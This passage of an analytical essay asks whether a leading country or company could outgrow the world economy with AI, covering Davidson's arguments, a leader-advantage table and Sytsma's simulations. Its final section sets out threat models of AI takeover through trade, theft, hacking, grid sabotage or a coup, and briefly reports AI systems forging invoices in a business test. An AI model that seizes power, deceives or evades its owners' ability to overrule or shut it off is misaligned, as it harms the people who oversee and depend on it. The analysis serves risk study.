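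If countries trade freely, the larger trading bloc grows faster, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, would need more than half before it could outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson considers this possible, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. (The calculation works only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3.) The United States would also have to manage without foreign suppliers, such as the makers of chip-making machines. Davidson imagines this cutting output to a third for a while, a loss that might seem small if the economy then doubled every few months.

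The objection that Davidson finds most convincing is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. How much this helps them depends on how fast the leader is growing. If a follower does everything the leader does, but later, the leader's output is larger by a factor of

2^(delay / doubling time)

The table shows how much larger the leader is for delays of three months (roughly Raschka's figure for the best open model) and two and a half years (the shortest time Sytsma gives for building a chip factory).

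| Leader's output doubles every | Leader's extra output if the follower is 3 months behind | If the follower is 2.5 years behind |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.6% | 6% |
| 5 years | 4% | 41% |
| 1 year | 19% | 466% |

At present rates of growth, a delay of three months matters little. If output doubled every month, the leader would be eight times as large as a follower three months behind. The short lag between the best closed models and the open-weight models that match them is therefore good evidence against dominance in an economy like today's, but much weaker evidence in one that AI has sped up, unless copying speeds up too.

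Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its own companies would resist because they would want to sell AI abroad. For example, an American AI system might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots, and Germany would then have those robots. Government policy may also work against this effort. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and describes a plan for American dominance partly through technology exports. Exports earn money and influence, but on Davidson's analysis they also help other countries keep up.

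A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system could stay ahead even after everyone had the same technology.

Sytsma simulated 4,000 rivalries between two economies. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the two economies tended back towards equality. Sytsma drew the unknown quantities at random from wide ranges, so these proportions are not probabilities. One of these quantities, which determines whether a technological lead reinforces itself, ranged from −0.30 to 0.50. In the model, the gap always widens when this quantity is above zero, as it is in five-eighths of the range, so much of the result comes from the choice of range.

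The simulations are more useful for comparing causes. Of the 2,024 cases with a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent involved AI that improved itself. Nearly all the others came from leaders reinvesting their income in hardware. When the follower took strong measures to deny the leader chips and slow its expansion once the leader was five times as rich, this prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without self-improvement, but in only 12 per cent of the cases with it.

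Dominance would be much harder for a single company to achieve. Davidson supposes that a company has a monopoly on the best AI, starts with $1 trillion of factories and machines, and has nine months before rivals catch up. To overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion, it would need to double its capital nine times (2⁹ is 512), or once a month. Davidson first estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double after AI reached the human level, so the company would need nine years. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because the company might by then have AI well beyond the human level. Even so, it would have to build more industry than the rest of the world has, in full view of every government.

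### The bearing on catastrophic risk

The argument from luck applies to one kind of AI catastrophe, in which an AI system gradually gains power by trading more successfully than people do. Luck makes this catastrophe less likely when the system starts small, depends on a few large bets about what people want, and faces rivals with AI nearly as good. The catastrophe is more plausible if the system makes enough decisions for luck to average out, produces more cheaply than its rivals, and has a model that nobody else can get.

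An AI system that took power by means other than trade would not need to understand customers. It might steal money, break into other computers, sabotage a power grid or help a small group stage a coup. None of this would be harder if the markets for coats and songs were completely unpredictable. Systems told to make money may break the rules of trade anyway, as the false invoices in the 72-hour business test showed.

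Corporations are powerful but have not destroyed the world, and Grace's comparison of AI with them gives some reassurance about a gradual takeover. Grace considers the reply that corporations are safe because the people in them can rein them in, or because they are not clever or coherent enough to be dangerous. If so, Grace says, the case for AI risk has to rest on those differences. That is fair, so the comparison is least reassuring about a company with no human staff, where nobody can refuse an order, leak a document or resign.

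The argument from luck also barely applies if many AI systems together displace human-run firms. Suppose people run half of all firms and AI systems run the other half. Each year 10 per cent of the human-run firms and 5 per cent of the AI-run firms close, and the firms that replace them are split between people and AI systems in the same proportions as the survivors. Luck would matter a great deal to each firm, since a human-run firm would outlast an AI-run one almost a third of the time, and no single AI-run firm would need to dominate a market. But people would run only 16 per cent of firms after 30 years and 4 per cent after 60.

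Unpredictable markets make it hard to say which firms will survive, but they don't stop one kind of firm from replacing another. Laws that require human managers could stop it, as could customers who prefer them, or AI tools that cut human-run firms' closure rate to the same 5 per cent as AI-run firms'. People might also own all the AI-run firms and be much richer than they are now. The danger would then depend on whether the owners could still overrule the systems running their companies, or switch them off, when hardly anyone else knew how to do the work.
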